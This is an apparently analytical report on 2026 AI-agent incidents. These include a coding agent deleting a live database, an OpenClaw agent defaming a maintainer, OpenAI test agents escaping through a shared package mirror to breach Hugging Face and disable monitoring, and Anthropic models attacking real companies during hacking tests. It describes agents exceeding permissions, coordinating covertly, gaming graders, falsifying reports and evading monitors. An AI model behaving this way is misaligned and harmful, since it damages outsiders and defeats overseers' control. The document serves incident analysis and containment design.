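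The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. When a credential there did not match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request, and nobody had to confirm it.

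The volume turned out to hold the live database. Railway stored its customer-visible backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

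He had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he would never have stored it had he known it could also delete volumes. He also thought he was following the industry's advice by paying for the most capable model available and writing explicit safety rules into the project's settings. By his account, he was mistaken about what those rules could prevent.

Railway's reply, a post by Abdelwahab titled *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, contradicts Crane's claim that all Railway tokens carried full authority. Customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, but the token in this case covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the difference obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

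A narrower token might not have saved the database. The project tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where their holder can act, but not which actions are allowed. Crane probably needed to change the live service's domains, and a token for the live environment might still have been able to delete its storage. He needed a token that could edit domains and do nothing else, but the only permissions that Abdelwahab describes as granular belong to a login system for outside applications.

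The company and its customers got the data back, apparently in full. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Monday 27 April. Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site, but for more than 30 hours after the deletion it could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Crane's complaint about the backups was fair from his position, because he could neither see the surviving copy nor restore it himself.

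### A sandbox that protected only its operator

The agent MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Its anonymous operator sandboxed it, giving it its own virtual machine and accounts so that it could not leak his personal data. The accounts still let it propose changes to other people's software projects on GitHub, answer comments and publish posts on its own website.

In February 2026 the agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library, rejected the change because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. According to his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then researched him and published an attack of about 1,100 words, which contained invented details. Willison reports that the agent posted a link to the attack in reply to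 the rejection. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such failures, dates the incident to 11 February.

The harm was to Shambaugh's reputation, which is hard to measure, and the agent's operator can't undo it the way he could restore a database. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly from people who had read its post but not the full exchange. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that it later admitted an AI tool had made up.

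The operator had set up the agent to publish without anyone reading the text first. When the agent reported a comment on its work, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He says he set it up as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and that he neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand. After the reaction began, he told the agent to behave more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes his apology, which was conditional on the experiment having "personally harmed" Shambaugh.

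The operator didn't explain why he left the agent running for six days after the attack appeared. Shambaugh suspects he was too interested in the experiment to stop it. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did. That may have protected his privacy, but it also made it harder for any of them to notice a pattern of abuse.

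The operator's story could be false, since he is anonymous and has published no logs of his conversations with the agent. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that no agent was involved. The agent had worked for 59 hours almost without a break and produced long posts faster than a person could have researched them, which supports the first explanation. These are only Shambaugh's estimates, and he was the victim of the attack. Ezell and colleagues recommend that operators keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request. In this case, logs would probably have shown which explanation was correct.

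### Documented sandboxes and sandboxes in use

These cases became public because something went wrong, so they aren't evidence of how common uncontained agents are. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, an international group of researchers instead surveyed 30 prominent agents, collecting information about each one's design and safety features from public documents and correspondence with its developer. They found that most developers share little information about safety.

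A method like this measures what developers document, which can differ from what they or their customers do. MJ Rathbun ran in a virtual machine, but outsiders didn't know this until the operator came forward. Anyone who had judged PocketOS by its tools' documentation, however, would have considered it well protected. Crane notes that Cursor's documentation described guardrails that could stop commands from destroying live systems. A missing entry in an index is therefore evidence of poor transparency, but only a weak sign of a missing sandbox.

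The gap in containment is probably widest for agents that people install themselves, because each user chooses the set-up. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reports that many users put the agent on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, and left it on all day. A dedicated computer keeps the agent away from files on the owner's main one, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do with an email or bank account that the owner connects to it. If asked, some of these users would say confidently that they use a sandbox, even though the connected accounts pose the larger risk.

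### Set-up effort

The work of containing an agent may be a real obstacle for an ordinary user. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, says that installing OpenClaw securely takes some time and technical skill, and that without a few adjustments the software leaves a computer open to public access. Shlegeris, Crane and MJ Rathbun's operator do not give this work as a reason for the lack of containment, and the operator had already built a virtual machine.

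Skilled operators mainly had trouble noticing that they needed to take precautions. Shlegeris could have made a second account without administrator rights in a minute, but he was thinking about a network address. Nothing prompted Crane to ask whether a token for web domains could delete a database. A risk assessment includes an inventory of credentials so that operators consider such questions before they run an agent. But this only helps people who think of their task as an experiment, and apparently even Shlegeris, who studies these risks for a living, didn't think of his that way.

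### Tasks that need real accounts

Some tasks can't be done inside a sealed sandbox. An agent can't contribute to public software without internet access, so MJ Rathbun's operator had a sound reason to give the agent a GitHub account. Shlegeris's agent likewise needed access to his real desktop computer.

However, none of the five tasks needed all the access its agent had. MJ Rathbun could have saved its posts as drafts for the operator to publish, which would have taken him a few minutes a day. The AI Scientist needed one literature service, not the whole internet. At PocketOS the agent was working in the staging environment, so it needed no credential for the live system. The need for a real account justifies one connection with limited powers, but operators seem to use it to justify everything else the account can do.

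### Trust in a capable model

Operators may become less cautious because an agent has already done good work. Lemkin partly fits this pattern because he had written enthusiastically about Replit's product earlier in the same experiment. Anthropic's finding that experienced users more often let Claude Code act without approval also suggests this. Still, the evidence is limited, since no operator in these cases says that earlier successes persuaded them to remove a safeguard.

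Crane trusted the agent on reputation. He stresses that he was using the best and most expensive model, to rule out the objection that a better one would have behaved properly. But a better model may not be safer to run without containment. It may make fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage when it makes one. A weaker agent might have stopped at the mismatched credential, whereas this one found a token in an unrelated file and worked out how to use it.

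Crane told ABC News a few days later that the deletion had not changed his overall stance on AI, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. That is reasonable if agents save his company more work than such accidents create. But this accident also harmed the rental firms and their customers, who had not chosen to use an agent.

### Unsafe defaults

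The cases most strongly support unsafe defaults as the reason. The product Lemkin used kept development and live data together, and Crane's provider made the token with the broadest permissions the easiest to create. Sakana AI released the AI Scientist's code with a warning to run it in a container and restrict its web access, so the default was unsafe for anyone who skipped the warning.

Railway's old deletion settings were reasonable for scripts but dangerous for agents. According to Abdelwahab, a person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same request through Railway's API, the interface for other software, deleted the volume immediately and permanently. Most such programs were scripts that did exactly what an engineer had written in advance, so a delay would have been a nuisance. An agent uses the same interface but chooses its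 actions as it goes.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to backups and to deletions made through the API, and it plans to make clearer what each token can do. The delay is a good change because it protects every customer, including those who never read about PocketOS. But it covers only deletion, so it would not help if an agent used a stray token to send a copy of a customer database to a stranger.

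The company also encourages customers to connect agents through a newer service with short-lived tokens and a fixed list of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent connected this way can't "go rogue" is too strong. The agent at PocketOS bypassed the route that Railway had designed for agents by using an old token it found, and an agent connected to the new service could do the same if a broad token were still stored in a file. Crane asks for a stricter rule, under which a deletion would require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

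By the time the data was restored, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. The ADM+S Centre reports that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, announced several new security features. The agent that attacked Shambaugh was already running in a virtual machine and published through accounts it was supposed to use, so better isolation would not have protected him.

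### Instructions that operators took for barriers

Lemkin declared a freeze, Crane wrote safety rules, and MJ Rathbun's personality file included an order not to be an asshole. In each case the operator had thought about bad behaviour and relied on instructions to prevent it. This may be more dangerous than forgetting the problem, because operators who believe their instructions will restrain an agent have less reason to build a barrier that would.

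The rule that the agent later quoted at PocketOS was also worded too narrowly for its purpose. It covered destructive Git commands, and deleting a storage volume is not a Git command, although anyone who understood the rule would have seen that it applied in spirit. A person who writes rules has to foresee each kind of harm or rely on the model to extend them sensibly. If the token had lacked permission to delete, the agent could not have used it to delete the volume, whether or not Crane had foreseen that harm.

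Crane emphasizes the agent's "confession", in which it listed the principles it had violated. The agent wrote this after the deletion, in answer to his question, so it doesn't record how the agent made the decision. It is better evidence that the agent's instructions included the rules than of why they failed. Crane correctly concludes that such rules are advice and that the systems the agent calls have to enforce them. As an earlier warning, he cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent.

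MJ Rathbun could also change its own rules, because OpenClaw's standard personality file invites the agent to revise the file as it learns who it is. The operator does not know when the lines about standing one's ground and championing free speech were added, and Shambaugh thinks the agent may have written some of them. If so, the operator was relying on instructions he had not read in their current form.

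### Curiosity about an unrestricted agent

Shlegeris and the operator of MJ Rathbun each kept an agent running partly to see what it would do next. Researchers can have a serious reason to do the same, because they can't learn how an agent behaves unsupervised while supervising its every step. Similarly, a laboratory can't measure a model's full abilities with its safeguards on.

But such an experiment needs an environment where surprises are harmless or at least affect only the experimenter. Shlegeris's computer met that condition more or less by luck, since the agent could have found another machine on his network. The other experiment was bound to involve volunteers who had not agreed to take part and who had a rule against contributions without a human involved. The operator could have asked a project for permission, or had the agent work on a private copy of the software and shown the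 results to its maintainers. That would have answered his stated question of whether the agent could write useful code, though it would not have shown how the agent would react to a stranger's refusal. How far this makes him negligent or reckless depends on what he could foresee, and he foresaw at least enough risk to protect himself.

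## Why did OpenAI's isolated test environment fail in 2026?

Most of the operators in the last section had given an agent real access with little containment. OpenAI, by contrast, had built and tested an environment meant to keep its agents apart from one another and off the internet. In July 2026, the agents escaped through a shared service and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had seen agents misuse that service about six weeks earlier.

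### The environment and the reason for it

OpenAI gave each run its own container and controlled the network separately. Some runs could read web pages through a central service, but the runs that led to the breach had no direct connection to the internet.

The containers were connected to an internal package service, a mirror that fetched new packages from outside. OpenAI says it chose this design to keep containers from contacting public sources directly and to make installation more reliable. However, many workloads shared one credential for the service, and the service had its own route to the internet. The runs were therefore isolated only as long as no agent used the service for anything except packages.

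The company says the design balanced security and usefulness, given the threat as it understood it at the time. This is partly convincing, because an agent that can't install ordinary software will fail many tasks for reasons unrelated to its ability, and its score will be too low. But that only explains why the agents needed packages, not why unrelated runs shared a service where they could leave files for one another. A separate mirror for the hacking tests, filled in advance, probably wouldn't have spoiled many measurements.

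OpenAI had also switched off its product safeguards for these tests, which left containment and monitoring. The company already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes down as it works, on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI acknowledges that this monitoring did not run on the tests in this incident.

### Late May: one team sees agents online

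The failure began with broken tasks. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, but no internet access. The agent tried to get online through the package service and failed, but the attempt left a file there. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note asking if anyone had it. Other agents found notes like this and began to write their own, using the package service as a message board. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because the shared credential allowed them to write files.

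By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the package service, partly with information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet without permission. So some people at OpenAI knew that the environment was not keeping agents apart or offline. The company has not said which team this was, whom it told or why the runs continued.

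OpenAI could have imposed a fairly mild lockdown by disconnecting the package service from the internet, withdrawing the agents' permission to write to it and pausing the affected training runs. Some tasks would then have failed until staff loaded the missing packages.

Instead, the company started training another model. Willison dates this to 11 June in a timeline drawn from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The new model was meant to be highly persistent, and it later led the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI confirms that it trained the model while agents had both the message board and a route to the internet. The delay in closing these channels therefore gave the new model a chance to learn to use them.

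### 27 June: an alert and a decision to continue

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a security tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. The responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and to move around the network. The on-call staff knew much of what the other team had known in May, and they advised that the run did not need to stop.

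OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. One likely explanation is that the responders thought the agents were doing their assignment, since a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. But the package service was not part of the assignment, and the responders already knew the agents were using it to move around.

This was probably the least disruptive lockdown available to OpenAI at any point. Staff only needed to stop one test, and its results were already doubtful. The agents were swapping notes, so the test couldn't show what each of them could do alone.

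### 5 to 7 July: a repair and a restart

The agents kept their administrator rights for about nine days. Their traffic eventually overloaded the package service, which failed late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised and other signs that agents had taken control.

This led to the smaller lockdown of 5 July, after which OpenAI rebuilt the service. The company reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's developer, on 6 July. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know the board existed or what the communication between agents meant. On-call staff had identified it eight days earlier.

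The intruders were OpenAI's own test agents, and when the company restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, new agents had the same kinds of tasks and the same reasons to look for a way out. The rebuild would have been a reasonable response to an outside attacker, who usually has to find another flaw after a repair and may give up. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, soon after the rebuild. About 35 hours later, an agent succeeded.

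OpenAI could have kept the hacking tests closed until someone had worked out why agents had taken over a package service. That would have delayed its measurements, perhaps by weeks, but it would also have given the May team, the on-call staff and the July responders time to compare what they knew.

### 8 to 20 July: the breach and its discovery

On 8 July, agents set up a new message board. The next day, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through the shared package service, using a flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about.

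Once online, agents found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its servers. The agents obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

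During those three days, OpenAI could have stopped the runs, cut network access or revoked credentials, but nobody there knew about the breach. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the monitoring was inadequate and the company remained unaware of the breach for a week.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI, a worried customer, got in touch the next day to ask about its own data. On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, a security tool flagged unusual use of credentials linked to the package service. By then, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own cloud systems. They read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

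Responders stopped the first runs five and a half hours after the alert. If they had stopped every run within half an hour of the alert, the agents would have lost their access about two hours before reading the secrets.

### Unsolvable tasks, long runs and rewards for cheating

Most agents in these tests never joined the message board. Those that did were usually stuck. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, but that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved:

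(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

ExploitGym had already warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, so OpenAI could have expected a problem there. Nobody can be sure which of the 198 tasks are impossible and which are only very hard, so removing them all could hide the first success on a very hard task, which the test is meant to detect. A better remedy is to offer agents an acceptable way to give up, like the reporting tool that reduced escapes in Anthropic's Siren study. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

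Long runs also contributed to the failure. To measure the models' maximum ability, OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can. The longer the agents worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and find the board. Limiting run length is therefore a safeguard, but a limit low enough to help might also prevent the test from measuring the models' maximum ability.

OpenAI's training had made all this worse. In one training run that contributed to the persistent model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them when their tools were missing or broken, and sometimes earned a reward for it. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software got hold of the original, copied it and received full credit. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an essay in which Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, gives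 a similar explanation. When a scoring program fails to detect cheating, he writes, it rewards the cheating, and the model becomes more likely to cheat again.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 run transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

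Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and about 700 that took part in the attack. The attack spread quickly, and over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at its height soon joined. A few agents refused, but many that had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical went ahead because it might help the others. Keeping agents apart therefore deserves as much effort from operators as keeping them offline, since an agent that had found the board by then would probably take part.

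The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that went looking for the solutions to their tasks, but within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI's shorter summary of the incident, published the same day, gives much the same account. Because the agents could already produce correct answers, better protection for the answers would not have removed the reason for the attack.

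Wijk and colleagues found small false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, whereas OpenAI observed no tampering that reached the logs of its graders and monitors. These findings are hard to reconcile, though they may refer to different records. Investigators of a future incident should still not assume that an agent's transcript is accurate.

OpenAI set the scope of this work. The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the events of May, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation or its planned remedies. The public therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's account of which staff knew what.

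The investigation had other limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they considered how the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and their openness about this pressure makes the report more credible.

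Forlini points out that OpenAI has also not published the instructions it gave the agents. This matters because the company's later experiments suggest that a product's instructions and harness together can greatly reduce attacks on outside systems.

### Unknown flaws or missed warnings

OpenAI's main explanation is that the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about, and that the warning signs became clear only with hindsight. It also describes the incident as an outlier, produced by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, a persistent model and messages that led agents away from their goals.

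The flaw that agents used on 9 July was new, so repairing the earlier ones could not have fixed it. But staff had known since late May that agents could reach the internet through the package service, and OpenAI could have closed that route without knowing about the new flaw. It closed the route on 20 July by blocking the research environment's access to the service, and later removed the service from that environment altogether.

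OpenAI also had some reason to expect this combination of events. It had trained the model to be persistent, the benchmark came with a warning about impossible tasks, and two groups of staff had seen the message board before July.

OpenAI could reasonably argue that the warning on 8 May is clear only in hindsight. An agent tried to get online that day and failed, apparently without anyone noticing. That argument is much weaker for 27 June, when responders correctly identified what the agents were doing and let them carry on. OpenAI seems uncertain how much to concede. It writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but uses "should have" in its summary.

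Critics put more weight on the warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several of them and failed to act on them. The blogger thezvi, in *What Happened*, argues that the agents should never have had permission to write to the package service, and that a company should treat any attempt to break out as a serious failure, even if it had no chance of success. The second suggestion is good because the failed attempt of 8 May could then have been the first warning, if a monitor had caught it. Withdrawing write permission would probably have prevented the May board but not the July one, because, according to Wijk and colleagues, agents could post on the later board with only the permissions they needed to install packages. The runs needed separate services, or one that stored nothing on an agent's behalf.

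Another criticism is that OpenAI was slow to patch. On 19 July, agents took control of one of its machines through a flaw in the Linux kernel that was already public. OpenAI calls the flaw recent but does not say how many days it had gone unrepaired. Updating a large research cluster takes time, but machines that run agents under orders to find security flaws should be among the first updated. By OpenAI's account, this break-in played no part in the earlier attack on Hugging Face. It still makes it harder to attribute everything that happened in July to flaws that nobody could have known about.

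On the whole, the critics' argument is stronger. Good engineers could have missed the new flaw, but the decisions of 27 June and 7 July did not depend on knowing about it.

### The changes OpenAI made

OpenAI now requires high-risk code from its models to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, but this alone would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. An agent had already taken control of a virtual machine on 9 July, and the network controls stopped it from going further.

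The network changes address the cause more directly. High-risk workloads now have separate controls at the sandbox and the surrounding cluster, so a mistake in one layer should not be enough to let an agent out. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach. Independent firewalls are supposed to keep a compromised service from changing its own limits.

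OpenAI now monitors the chain of thought in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, uses tools. It estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Still, a monitor can detect agents without much difficulty when their reasoning openly describes plans to attack another company.

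The most useful change may be the rule that staff must pause a run if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. The 27 June alert was correct, and if OpenAI had classed it as severe, the rule would have required a pause, however harmless the activity looked to the staff on call. OpenAI is also putting in writing who must be told about such alerts, which addresses the failure to pass on what the May team had seen.

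OpenAI paused some of its training to make these changes, at what it calls significant cost. It also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### The Medicare portal and other late discoveries

Many of the incidents OpenAI has disclosed since August happened before these changes. They show how much the company had overlooked, but they can't be used to judge whether the changes work.

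On 18 June, an agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare portal and opened some public and private files. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, while reviewing past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data.

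OpenAI took 54 days to discover the access and another 30 to tell the Australian government. The first delay was a monitoring failure that the new system might prevent, but the second was unrelated to monitoring. During those 30 days, the government could do nothing about its portal. In July, by contrast, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face the same day it found that company's credentials among the agents' files.

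In mid-September, the company introduced deadlines for publicly disclosing incidents. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* lists six business days for a case that is ready and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve third parties, so there may be no firm deadline for cases in which outsiders need to protect themselves. The rule would be better with a short deadline for warning the affected organisation and a longer one for publishing the details.

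By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. The company rated two of the four newest as critical. In one, an agent got past access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data about hospital beds. In the other, an agent looking up public data entered an organisation's internal systems and changed them. Another agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and made an unauthorised payment. In its reasoning, it had questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the money was "effectively abandoned".

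OpenAI has also confirmed that its models accessed US government websites, including those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It has notified dozens of organisations, and its review will take several months. The number of cases suggests that the agents' behaviour in July was not an outlier, although the Hugging Face attack still stands out for its scale and coordination.

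### The September incident

The first clear test of the changes came on 20 September, when an agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. Its sandbox was supposed to have no internet access, but the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that one query asked for the capital of France.

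The monitoring worked well this time, detecting the activity after about 15 minutes, and a person responded to the alert within another three. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop it by hand. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, discusses this delay alongside proposals by US lawmakers for compulsory kill switches.

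If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. This agent did no known damage, but on 19 July agents had read the 956 secrets within two hours and 40 minutes of the first alert. A more dangerous agent could have done the same in September while someone at OpenAI already knew about it.

OpenAI's review also found that other agents had reached outside services through the same gap, and that its monitors had underrated the severity of some of these cases. For example, when an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, the monitors sometimes treated this as a failure to get out. This error is easy to make when a monitor judges an agent by its results. Any contact with an outside service should have counted as a breach, whether or not the reply was useful.

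The gap shows that the promised network layers did not yet cover every route. OpenAI was still introducing its new controls in stages, so the gap is stronger evidence against resuming training before the plan was complete than against the plan itself. The company has since added two independent blocks for this route, either of which should be enough. It paused training with tools for its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades made after July had proved insufficient. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety non-profit, told Hindustan Times that the big question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or "slap a Band-Aid on this" and restart training.

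The time that OpenAI needed to discover an incident does seem to have fallen sharply:

| Incident | Date | OpenAI found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | September | More than two months |
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7–9 days |
| Queries to a chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | About 15 minutes |

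Part of this improvement may not be real, because the mid-October list can include only incidents that OpenAI found quickly. A September incident that took two months to discover would not be on it. A fair comparison won't be possible until the review of past runs covers the autumn.

In August, OpenAI still planned to allow its models live internet access for some research, case by case. By October, it reported that it had blocked this access during all training and evaluation, and had extended its monitoring to cover both. OpenAI had explained the original design as a compromise between usefulness and security, which it has now largely given up.

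Blocking internet access doesn't protect the monitoring, which is inside OpenAI's own network. On 6 October, a model used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in a test. Two weeks later, OpenAI said that its agents had disabled parts of an internal system for detecting misbehaviour (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*). There had been a warning of this too on 19 July, when agents read secrets that included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A monitor needs the same separation from the agents as the outside world does, and its credentials need to be kept where no agent could reach them.

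## Why did other tests reach real systems on the internet?

OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that the company had meant to keep closed. In several other tests in 2026, agents reached outside systems without escaping, because they already had an internet connection. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used the contractor Irregular, whose test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute and the research company Trajectory Labs had connected their agents on purpose.

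Mistaken and intentional internet connections need different remedies, though the outsiders whose systems were reached may not care about the difference. An operator can find a mistaken connection with a simple test before the first run. If the connection is intentional, the operator has to decide whether the experiment needs it and who will monitor it.

### Anthropic's three incidents

Irregular builds simulated company networks and has AI models attack them. In the tests that went wrong, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information, an exercise called capture the flag. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but did not limit where it could look. Irregular's machines were in fact online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies but does not explain what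 each expected of the other.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target. Irregular had unknowingly given the fictional company a name that matched a real website's address, and the model found the real company and broke into its systems. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious harm of the three incidents. The model's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the company as real in all four runs but continued each time, having decided in two of the runs that the real company must be part of the exercise.

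Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

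An unreleased research model could not reach its target either, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it noticed that the machine was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the machine was real and stopped.

The newest of the three models behaved best, but Anthropic is right to be cautious about this, because the models faced different scenarios and nobody had designed the tests as a comparison. The research model also stopped only after it had broken into a company, so its better judgement shortened the incident but did not prevent it.

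The false statement in the prompt probably made matters worse. A model that knows nothing about its network can take a real website as a sign that it is online, but if its operator has told it that it has no internet access, it can explain away anything real it finds as part of the test. Anthropic thinks Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had disclosed the connection.

### The checks that both companies missed

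Irregular supplied the environment, so it was well placed to test whether the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic had presented a claim about those machines to its model as fact, and could have asked for proof or run the test itself. Anthropic says checking every internet route beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also says both companies could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

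The earliest incidents date from April and went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives some reasons why nobody noticed the incidents. The company usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that the model is supposed to make. These reasons are not a good excuse, because Anthropic's tests were not supposed to be online at all. A monitor could have looked for any connection to an address outside the test network, without having to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

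Anthropic now plans to monitor test transcripts continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its contractors' work more rigorously. It also wants to train its models further, because it thinks Mythos 5 went too far even for a model that believed it was in a simulation. When it published its account, it was discussing an independent review with METR. The company says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a useful rule for anyone who hires a contractor, because if each side relies on the other to check the network, neither may do it.

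Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the open connection and for most of what the models did while they believed the prompt, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that it had reached a real company.

### Irregular's part in the OpenAI, Meta and Google cases

On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website. OpenAI (2026) says that its models, like Claude, had been told in their prompt that they had no internet access. A week later, Meta confirmed a similar case. In a statement carried in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta attributes the internet connection to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Citing unnamed sources, Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*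 that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed the other company's internal systems. Meta's statement does not mention any changes, but the company told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

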